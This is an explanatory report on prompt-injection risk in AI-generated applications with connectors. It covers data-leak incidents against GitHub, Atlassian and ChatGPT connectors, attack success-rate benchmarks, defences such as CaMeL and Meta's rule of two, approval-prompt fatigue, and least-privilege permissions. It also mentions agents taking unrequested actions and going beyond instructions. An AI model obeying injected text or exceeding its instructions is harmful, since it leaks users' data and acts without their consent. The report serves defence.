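None of the public incidents in this section involved an artifact or a Site. The demonstrations against Antigravity and Kiro show that a builder can be misled, and several incidents below show the same for assistants that read connected data while answering a question. The evidence is weaker for shared pages and comments, because Anthropic documents a safeguard for reading other people's pages but no attack on them.

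### Why a valid token doesn't prevent it

Suppose the board's button has Claude summarise Ben's issues and posts the result to a chat channel. One customer's report leads Claude to include details of a security flaw that the company hasn't announced. The tracker returns those details because Ben is allowed to read them, and the chat service accepts the message because Ben is allowed to post there. His tokens are valid, with the right audience and scopes, and he pressed the button himself.

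Every check worked as intended. The checks establish who is making a request and whether that person may make it, but nothing in the request shows that a customer's sentence shaped the message. The board has become what Hardy called a confused deputy, because it uses Ben's authority to follow instructions that came partly from the customer.

Cancelling the token doesn't help much either, because nobody stole it. If Ben disconnects the tracker, the report is still there when Chloe opens the board, and her account can read more issues than his. Narrower permissions would limit what a misled model could reach but wouldn't prevent it from being misled.

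A shared application also gives an attacker many chances to succeed with one piece of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can reach every agent that summarises it. With the release board, the attacker needs only one report, because the model reads it again when other people view the board.

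### Willison's three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through a model. The system can access private data, read content that an attacker could have written, and communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Each ability is common and useful, and an email assistant has all three as soon as it can read and send mail.

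Applied to the release board, the conditions depend on quite small choices by Ana:

| What the board does | Private data | A model reads outsiders' text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists Ben's issues | Yes | No | No |
| Lists them and posts a fixed "Release updated" message | Yes | No | Barely, because the text never changes |
| Shows Ben a summary written by Claude | Yes | Yes | No, if the code only displays the text |
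| Posts Claude's summary to an internal channel | Yes | Yes | To colleagues |
| Posts it to a channel that customers can read | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table covers only what happens when someone opens the board. Any of the versions could also expose Ana's session if Claude reads the reports while building it.

The risk in the fourth row is easy to underestimate because no data leaves the company, but a colleague can count as an outsider when data is restricted internally. If Chloe presses the button, Ben may read about issues that he doesn't have permission to see in the tracker.

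On a Claude artifact, the browser's rules block connections to most outside addresses, so data is more likely to leak through the board's own connectors. Almost any tool that writes something can leak it. For example, a reply on an issue may go to the customer who reported it.

Companies can also wrongly believe they have removed the third condition. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that injected text could make Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, leak data despite organisation-level controls on web search. PromptArmor's test logs contained issues from Atlassian's tracker Jira and documents from its document-sharing system Confluence.

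An application that meets only two of Willison's conditions for data theft isn't necessarily safe from other harm. A board with no way to send data out could still show Ben a false summary. If the board lets the model call tools, the model could close an issue that should have stayed open.

### Incidents with real connectors

On 26 May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published an attack on users of GitHub's MCP server. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories. An attacker wrote instructions in an issue on a user's public repository, where anyone may open one. When the user's agent read the issue, the instructions could lead it to copy data from the user's private repositories to somewhere public. The case appears in a catalogue of MCP flaws by sammorrowdrums.

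The server had done only what the user's token allowed, so GitHub couldn't fix this by correcting a faulty check. It later added an optional lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories from the agent if the person who wrote it doesn't have write access. That removes most strangers' text, but it makes the agent less useful to a project that wants help with strangers' bug reports.

Ana's situation is closer to an attack on Atlassian's MCP server that the network security company Cato demonstrated and Willison summarised in 2025. An outsider, who needed no account inside the company, submitted a support ticket containing instructions. When an employee used an AI action on the ticket, the model followed those instructions with the employee's permissions. It could change internal records or copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. Cato advised blocking or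 flagging tool calls that create or edit records.

ChatGPT's connectors had a comparable problem. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes attacks, found by the security company Radware, in which injected instructions could take data from connected services. Some versions needed no click from the user, and some persisted or spread from one person to the next. OpenAI patched the flaw on 16 December 2025.

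In 2026, Kong, which makes software for managing traffic between programs, disclosed a flaw in the MCP server for its Konnect platform. OSV's *CVE-2026-13341*, a public vulnerability record, attributes the flaw to untrusted analytics data. An attacker could insert text into that data, and a model that read it might make requests the user hadn't intended or expose credentials. The record lists a severity of 7.4 out of 10 and a fix in version 1.0.0. Anyone deciding whether a connector returns "untrusted content" could easily overlook traffic statistics, because few people would expect a stranger to be able to write to them.

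The most recent case concerns Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* page reports that in November 2026 NebuSec, a security firm, showed how one malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations and stored memories without Muse displaying an approval prompt. The researchers could extend the attack to the credentials Muse keeps for connected accounts. Artifacts keep credentials away from the page's code, which would at least prevent an attack through the artifact's page from reaching them. Meta has fixed all the weaknesses NebuSec described.

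NebuSec's work was a laboratory demonstration, and the GitHub and Atlassian cases were also researchers' own tests. These tests show that the attacks worked against real products, but not how many people have fallen victim to one, and victims may notice little when an attack succeeds.

### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, an early standard test for tool-using agents, appeared in 2024. It contains 629 security test cases, according to *Breaking the Protocol* (2026). A fixed set like this is convenient for comparing models, but attackers change their text once it stops working.

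Dziemian and colleagues ran a public prompt injection competition. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the participant controlled part of something the agent would read, such as an email or a file. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action without any sign of it in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

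The participants had advantages over a customer filling in Ana's form, because they could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But they got only one turn with the agent, and all the models are now old. The participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

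A newer benchmark gives much higher figures. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models in an otherwise identical test environment with 16 MCP servers and 75 tools. Each model faced 25 types of attack, with five variants of each type and three runs of each variant, for 3,375 trials across all models. With no scanning of inputs, attacks succeeded in 64.4% of trials on average, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3.

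The two studies measured success differently, so the gap between their rates doesn't show that models became far easier to mislead. The competition counted all of its participants' failed attempts, whereas Birhan and colleagues wrote a small set of attacks and kept only scenarios in which the attack exercised its intended mechanism. They also included attacks on the network connection, some of which no model could detect or resist. Attacks through servers and tools, the closest match to a poisoned issue, succeeded 62.5% of the time, but this group also includes servers that are themselves malicious.

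#### Figures from the AI companies

Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1 include a benchmark that grew out of the same competitions. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. Without safeguards specific to prompt injection, an attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. For scenarios in which the agent used tools, the closest match to a board with connectors, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

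These scores are sensitive to the attacks in the benchmark, so the problem may be further from solved than it looks. Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% at release, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September card, the same model's rate is 4.8%. Between the two, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic started testing with more of its general safeguards on.

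Anthropic also tests with attackers that improve as they go. For coding and computer use, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The table gives Fable 5.1's results with and without added safeguards. The safeguards for coding and computer use are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Browsing uses auto mode, which adds a second check on the model's actions to these probes.

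| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use through the screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

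With the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. The 12.80% success rate is the relevant figure if an attacker gets only one attempt, but an attacker with 200 attempts would eventually get through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. A public bug form may allow many attempts, although a stream of odd reports might attract attention.

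Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and a real attacker wouldn't know the target so well. Anthropic still plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

Anthropic screens requests for dangerous cybersecurity content and passes some of them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The screening therefore increased exposure to prompt injection, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have shown.

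OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 separate direct attacks by the user from attacks hidden in material the model reads, which includes connected data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the difference was largest for the version called Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in an August 2026 update but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages, tool responses and similar content. The other two versions, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the hidden attacks.

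Readers can't use the companies' figures to rank their products against each other because the tests differed. According to a VentureBeat comparison, OpenAI tested connectors against known attacks for the earlier GPT-5.5 and published a single score. Anthropic tested four other kinds of setting and reported how the rate of successful attacks rose with more attempts. Neither company's figures cover a generated application that passes a viewer's issues to a model.

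A low attack success rate can also be short-lived. In February 2026, all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, VentureBeat reported. By September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the newer Opus 5 with probes off. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the newer model is weaker, but it does show that one attacker's failure is poor evidence that the next will fail. Commenting in June on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed, Willison (2026) accepted that training now makes these attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a system in which one success could do irreversible damage.

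### Defences and their costs

Scanning uses a second program to look for instructions in the data before the main model acts on it. The probes in Anthropic's tests are one example. Birhan and colleagues tried a version of this on eight of their attacks. A separate model with no tools read the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool responses, and allowed or blocked each one. The average success rate of the attacks fell by 48.8% relative to the unprotected setup.

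A scanner that checks a tool's response runs after the call, so blocking the response doesn't undo anything the tool has already changed. The scanner can also miss text that its makers didn't anticipate. Dziemian and colleagues note that many defences that looked perfect in their first tests have since been defeated by attackers who adapted to them.

#### Planning before reading

Another approach is to expect some injected text to get through and try to keep it from determining which action the system takes. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design of this kind called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

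Take the request "summarise this week's issues and post the summary to the release channel". The process would go roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the request but none of the issues. It writes a short program that fetches the issues, has them summarised and posts the result to the release channel.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs that program and fetches the issues.
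3. A second model reads the issues and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't call anything even if an issue misleads it.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security rules.
5. If the rules allow it, the interpreter posts the summary.

A customer's report can't add a step or change the channel, because the planning model set both before any model read the report. If an issue is restricted to administrators, a rule can also stop a summary of it from going to a wider channel. But the second model still reads the report, so the summary may be false or incomplete.

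On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Some of the difference comes from tasks that can't be planned in advance, such as "Do whatever the customer asks in the latest report", where the next action depends on the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the security rules, which will interrupt people constantly if they are too strict. Microsoft's related method, FIDES, also tracks how information flows through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

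Ana's board has a little of this structure. Claude writes the code once, and if the board calls no model, the code makes the same kinds of calls whatever the issues contain. The resemblance is weaker if Claude read customers' reports while writing the code, because those reports may have influenced the code. The board also lacks CaMeL's labels, so nothing checks whether an issue that Chloe can read is suitable for the channel where her summary goes.

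#### Meta's rule of two

Meta turned the idea behind Willison's conditions into a design rule in October 2025. Under its rule of two, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these abilities in one session:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

The last ability in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it includes closing an issue as well as sending its contents elsewhere. The rule therefore also covers damage that involves no theft. If a task needs all three abilities, Meta calls for human approval of actions or another reliable check.

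Following the rule means removing a function. A board that summarises customers' reports and has access to Ben's private issues could show him the summary but not post it unsupervised. Ana could keep the posting if Claude summarised only issues written by employees, but she would need a reliable way to identify them. Untrusted text would still get in if an employee pasted a customer's email into an issue.

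An agent with only two of the abilities may still do harm. For instance, one that reads strangers' text and can change records could close every public bug report, even without access to private data.

#### Reading a colleague's page through a summary

When Claude reads another person's artifact, it gets a summary, which is a narrower protection. If Ben asks which bugs are still open, Claude receives an answer and perhaps a note that the page contains text addressed to an AI model.

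Claude Code also asks Ben before it reads some pages. If a page is a public artifact that belongs to another organisation, Claude Code asks even in auto mode, which otherwise lets a classifier approve many actions. If the session runs in a mode where Claude Code can't ask, Claude can't read the page.

Some work needs exact text, which a summary can leave out, so Claude Code also saves the page's full source in a local file that Claude can open when necessary. An editor's session must open this file before it can change and republish the board. Ben, who only wants to know about open bugs, benefits from the summary, but a colleague whom Ana has made an editor may have Claude read the whole page, including any customer reports saved in it.

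Anthropic hasn't published a success rate for attacks on the summary step. Its September injection tests cover coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, with no separate figure for shared artifacts. Its guide also doesn't describe a similar summary for comments, which Claude may have to read closely to answer.

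## What approval prompts protect against

Under Meta's rule of two, an agent that needs all three risky abilities requires human approval. Claude and ChatGPT ask Ben for approval before Ana's board can use his accounts, but how much this protects him depends on what he is approving and whether he reads the request.

### Four kinds of approval

Ben approves a connection when he signs in to the tracker and lets Claude or ChatGPT use his account there. He approves an application when he lets Ana's board use that connection. If he approves a tool, such as "post message", the board can use it repeatedly with any text. If he approves a single action, such as one message to one channel, he has to approve the next one separately.

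| What Ben approves | Claude artifact | ChatGPT Site |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | He signs in when he adds the connector, unless his employer has set it up for him | He connects the app to his ChatGPT account |
| Application | Claude asks before the page's first connector call | The Site requests access, and he chooses which of his accounts it may use |
| Tool | Claude lists the apps and tools the artifact will use, and he can turn individual tools off | He reviews the requested data and actions, and chooses how much access to allow |
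| Single action | Never, because artifacts can't use tools that need this | OpenAI's instructions for visitors don't mention it |

When Ben approves an artifact, his choice of tools carries over to later uses of the same artifact, according to Anthropic's general help page. If he refuses the whole request, the refusal lasts only until he reloads the page, according to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code artifacts. That guide doesn't specify how long an approval lasts, but the general page presumably applies to Claude Code artifacts too.

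A refusal therefore doesn't last as long as an approval. If Ben declines, Claude asks again the next time he loads the board, while a single approval may stop the requests. To refuse something permanently, he has to approve the board and turn off the tools he doesn't want it to use. For example, he could turn off "post message" but leave "list issues" on so that he still sees his issues.

According to OpenAI's instructions for Site visitors, one visitor's approval doesn't let other visitors use that person's accounts. The instructions don't give an expiry date for approvals.

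ChatGPT users have more detailed choices in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that shows the app and the proposed action. The user may be able to deny the action, allow it once, or allow it and future low-risk actions. Some people with personal accounts can also choose "Always allow", but members of a company workspace don't get that choice on these cards. Ben might therefore have to approve each message he asks ChatGPT to post, while a Site with "Read and write" access could post for him after one earlier approval.

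These permissions can differ between two accounts connected to the same app. If a follow-up call used a different account from the first call, the setting the user had chosen for the first account wouldn't apply. OpenAI advises users to check the app, the account and the proposed action before they approve a request.

### Tools that need approval every time

Anthropic doesn't explain why it keeps tools that need approval for each action away from artifacts, but a destructive tool illustrates the effect. On company plans, an owner can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", according to Anthropic's guide to connectors. Suppose an owner has chosen "Needs approval" for deleting issues. If artifacts could use that tool after one general approval, Ana's board could delete issues for Ben without asking again, and the owner's setting wouldn't protect him there.

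The exclusion also keeps a page from showing Ben one approval prompt after another, but it means each tool is either available after his first approval or missing.

If "post message" is among the missing tools, and the exclusion follows the owner's setting, the obvious way to fix Ana's button is to change the tool to "Always allow". But that setting applies to everyone in the organisation who uses the connector, so the change could also remove the approval prompt from their conversations with Claude.

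Ben's first approval has to cover every tool that remains. The list shows him that the board may read issues and post messages, but not which channel it will post to next month or what the messages will contain. It also doesn't show that the board will copy text from the tracker into the chat. Both actions are routine, and the risk may come from combining them.

The Model Context Protocol leaves these choices to the host. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to deny tool calls, and that applications make clear which tools they expose to the model. These recommendations are written for a model that chooses tools during a conversation. On the release board, the page's code chooses the tools, and Ben can deny a whole tool but not a particular call.

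### Tool annotations

To decide which tools deserve a prompt, a host needs some idea of what each one does. MCP servers can supply this through annotations, which are short descriptions of a tool's behaviour. Since March 2025, the protocol has had four that concern risk:

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
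| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something instead of only adding | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

The defaults are worst-case assumptions, so a host that follows them would treat an unlabelled "list issues" tool as one that might delete things. The Model Context Protocol project reported in March 2026 that many servers omit the annotations and that hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

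A host might skip the prompt for a tool labeled read-only and show a warning before running one labeled destructive. But the server supplies these labels, which are called annotations. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a host that relied on the label would skip the prompt that might have stopped the deletion. The specification therefore calls all annotations hints and requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

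Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned the idea during the original review. He thought the information would be useful if reliable, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. As a compromise, the specification lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

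Ana's company can reasonably give some weight to hints from an established tracker, but even accurate hints don't fully describe a tool's risk. "List issues" is read-only, yet it may bring customers' text into the board, and its risk depends on what else the board can do with that text. Ben probably wouldn't see the hints either, because as of March no MCP client displayed them in its approval prompts, according to Model Context Protocol.

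A host could have a model classify the tools instead. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried this with 120 tools that three people had already labelled. The model correctly identified the main kind of action for 90% of the 100 tools not used to refine its instructions. When Yan simulated a user who had banned one kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools of that kind and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The model relied on names and descriptions from the server, so a dishonest server might mislead it too. Yan didn't test this.

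### Whether people read the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither article gives the number of prompts or the time period behind its figure, so the difference doesn't show that people became less careful.

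A high approval rate could be correct, since most requests are probably safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they do push back when they read something closely. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the two rates are only loosely comparable.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it included a request that people should have refused. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

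Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to matter, but about five in six people missed the danger before they had seen many prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing manual approval, but with a measured rate of 13.6%, the bias would have to be very large for the true rate to be reassuring.

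People may miss dangerous requests partly because the prompts don't explain them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and people's files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, people had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files. Ben's prompt for the board has a similar weakness, because it names the tools but doesn't show what the code will do with them.

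People's own accounts are more favourable, but many admit to skimming. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

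About three quarters of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and almost all said they were more willing to grant read-only access. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are.

The problem is older than AI agents. Felt and colleagues studied it in 2012 among Android users, who had to accept a list of permissions when they installed an application. Salerno and colleagues summarise the Android research as showing limited attention and comprehension among users.

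Most of this evidence comes from programmers who face dozens of prompts in a session. Ben may see only one when he opens the board, so he has less reason to be tired of them. But he has come to see the issues, the request concerns a colleague's work, and declining would leave a gap in the page.

Yan's main experiment used people more like Ben, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones.

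Some of them may have read the request and liked the idea. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind, but only 12 let it read private messages. The figure therefore reflects both inattention and real consent, and Yan's data can't fully separate the two.

### Fewer and better-timed prompts

If people stop reading frequent prompts, one answer is to save prompts for decisions that matter. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automatic review that users couldn't inspect and had little control over. The proposed systems tried to reduce the user's work in other ways, such as predicting permissions from the user's request,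 but none fully combined low effort with formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

An application can show fewer prompts by reusing an earlier answer within limits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within a set range of tools and arguments. With a rule like that, Ben could approve posts to the release channel without approving posts everywhere. ConLeash's developers tried it with 16 people, a small sample for judging whether it would prevent mistakes.

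The timing of approval prompts may also matter. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than the whole task at the end, since an early error can spoil everything that follows. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more errors.

Yan measured whether people caught unrequested actions, and the results don't favour fewer prompts. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and asked the participant about the rest, including all 7 unrequested ones. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

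| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The second group tests the idea most directly. It saw the same 7 unrequested actions as the first group, but with 3 ordinary requests among them instead of 11, and didn't block more of them. But the whole study took about 11 minutes on average, and the first group's 18 prompts may be too few to cause the fatigue that a shorter list is meant to prevent.

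The third group blocked less than the first, and the difference was statistically significant. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Setting the rules may have made them feel safer, but the groups differed in several ways and Yan doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

#### Replacing the person with a classifier

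Anthropic addresses this in Claude Code with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed.

That test used clearly dangerous commands. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't necessarily authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

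On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Tools set to "Needs approval" may then run without a person's approval. According to Hartherz, in *Claude*, a developer's short guide to read-only connectors, auto mode treats tools with that setting as allowed. People who want to decide for themselves can have Claude always ask before it uses a particular connector tool in chat or Cowork.

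Auto mode would be harder to apply to Ana's board. The classifier compares Claude's actions with what the user has typed, but Ben hasn't typed anything when he presses "Post update". His only instruction is the label on the button, which comes from the same code that makes the call. A preview of the message would have the same limitation if the board's code supplied it. It could help Ben notice a mistake, such as the wrong channel, but malicious code could show him one message and send another.

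## How permissions can be narrowed

Approval prompts protect Ben only when he notices that something is wrong with a request, but a limit on what the release board can do works even if he isn't paying attention. Such limits apply the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975.

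The principle is hard to apply to AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. Ana's board is an easier case because its code stays the same between updates and it only needs to read issues and post to one channel.

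AI companies and connected services already offer several kinds of limit, listed here roughly from the broadest to the narrowest:

| Limit | Who sets it | What enforces it | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation switch | An owner or administrator | The host | That one application is acceptable and another isn't |
| Role | An administrator | The host | A difference between two applications that the same person opens |
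| Connector list | An administrator, for the organisation or one team | The host | Which of a connector's actions are acceptable |
| Individual tool | An administrator, or the viewer when approving an artifact | The host | Which issue or channel the tool may touch |
| Token scope | The service defines scopes, the client requests some, and the user or employer approves them | The service's MCP server | Which application is using the connection |
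| Particular records | The service's administrator | The service | That an application needs only part of what the viewer may read |
| Time limit | The authorisation server or identity provider | The service's MCP server | What the application may do before the time runs out |
| Declaration | The model that writes the application, at the author's request | The host | Which channel a message may go to, or how data may move between two connectors |

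### Organisation switches and roles

An owner of the company's Claude account can stop connector calls from every artifact with one switch. OpenAI has a similar switch for Sites, and says that allowing connected apps there covers future Sites as well as current ones. Such a switch is useful in an emergency, but a company worried only about Ana's board would also disable everyone else's dashboards by using it. The company could instead delete the board through Anthropic's Compliance API.

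Roles allow more selective limits. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* explains how administrators can give each role its own access to connectors and tools. A role can narrow the organisation's general tool policy but can't exceed it.

When one person holds several roles, by contrast, the most permissive one applies. If Ben belongs to a contractors' group whose role blocks the chat service and a release team whose role allows it, he can use the service. An administrator who blocked it for contractors might assume Ben has no access, so Anthropic shows a warning when two roles conflict and lets administrators look up a member's combined permissions.

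Custom roles don't apply to owners of the Claude account, who have full access to all features. If Chloe is an owner as well as a tracker administrator, only the organisation-wide policy limits the tools she can use through Claude. The company could then restrict Ben carefully but leave Chloe, who has more authority, with almost no restrictions.

A role can also prevent its members from creating artifacts, but they can still open artifacts that colleagues share with them. The restriction therefore limits how many people can create artifacts but doesn't protect the people who view them.

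New roles default to "Needs approval" on every connector. Artifacts can't use tools that need approval for each action, so if that restriction follows role settings, the board would show no issues to people in a new role. An administrator could fix this by allowing only "list issues", but setting the whole connector to "Always allow" would be quicker.

### Connectors and individual tools

The French AI company Mistral lets administrators choose which connectors each workspace can use. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors*, from June 2026, gives the example of a finance workspace that can reach internal data but not the open web, while engineers get developer tools and internet access. Not combining internal data with web access in the finance workspace still lets staff read sensitive data, but gives a misled model one less way to send it out.

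In Mistral, administrators can also turn off individual tools, such as one that deletes files, for the whole organisation or for one workspace. For automated jobs, the person who creates an API key (a credential for a program) decides whether the key can reach only the workspace's shared connectors or also that person's private ones. Mistral recommends pairing these keys with service accounts, so that a job doesn't run as the person who wrote it.

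OpenAI lets a company allow a plugin in ChatGPT but turn it off in Sites. Ben could then ask ChatGPT about his issues, while no Site could read them. This is one of the few controls that can be set differently for applications and conversations, but it applies to all Sites alike.

Tool settings can separate read access from write access. In Anthropic's example, an administrator allows a role to search Jira, the issue tracker, and blocks every other Jira tool. The blocked tools are hidden from Claude, so if a member asks it to create a ticket, it replies that it has no tool for that.

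Per-tool switches let an administrator restrict a connector only as finely as its developers divided it into tools. Mariano Gomez, who writes about Microsoft's business software, tried a new MCP server for managing Copilot Studio and counted 51 actions behind five documented tools (Gomez, 2026, *Copilot Studio*). Listing and deleting share a tool name, so an administrator can't use a per-tool switch to allow one and block the other.

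### Scopes, records and time

If Ben's token lacks the scope for posting, the chat service rejects a post even if Claude has a fault that lets the request through. Companies that use enterprise-managed authorisation can choose which scopes Claude may request and narrow them further for particular roles, according to Anthropic. (Its guide for administrators lists the feature as generally available, although other Anthropic documentation still calls it a beta.)

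AI companies don't always request the narrowest scopes that would work. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the minimum their tools needed. They found six connectors that requested too much:

| Connector | Operations allowed by the requested scopes | Operations allowed by the minimum scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
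| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only but requested permission to change and delete emails and events. The extra permission on Claude's file connector was optional. These results are from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

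Narrowing a connector's scopes may not affect tokens that users already hold. Anthropic says that in the version of Claude's desktop application that companies configure centrally, each user has to sign in again after an administrator changes a server's scopes.

The tracker's own permissions limit Ben to 40 issues, but an administrator chose those 40 for his whole job, not for Ana's board. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also describes limiting the data a tool returns, for example by removing sensitive fields. For the release board, a tool that returned only titles would keep descriptions and comments out of the page's memory, but the tracker's developers would have to provide that tool.

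AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials, with extra permissions that last only as long as the operation that needs them. A short-lived access token only partly achieves this, because a refresh token can extend Ben's permission to post for months after he last pressed the button. Every post in that time would still pass the server's checks. *CreepScope* (2026) also distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and removing authority once nobody needs it.

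### How the limits combine

A call succeeds only if every enforced limit allows it. Suppose the chat service's connector has 20 tools, and the scopes in Ben's token cover 12 of them. The company's administrator permits 8 of those 12. The board's code uses 2 of the 8, one to look up the release channel and another, "post message", to write to it.

The chat service rejects calls to the 8 tools outside the token's scopes, and Claude rejects calls to the 4 that the administrator hasn't permitted. Loosening one limit doesn't loosen the others. If the administrator permitted all 20 tools, Ben's token would still cover only 12.

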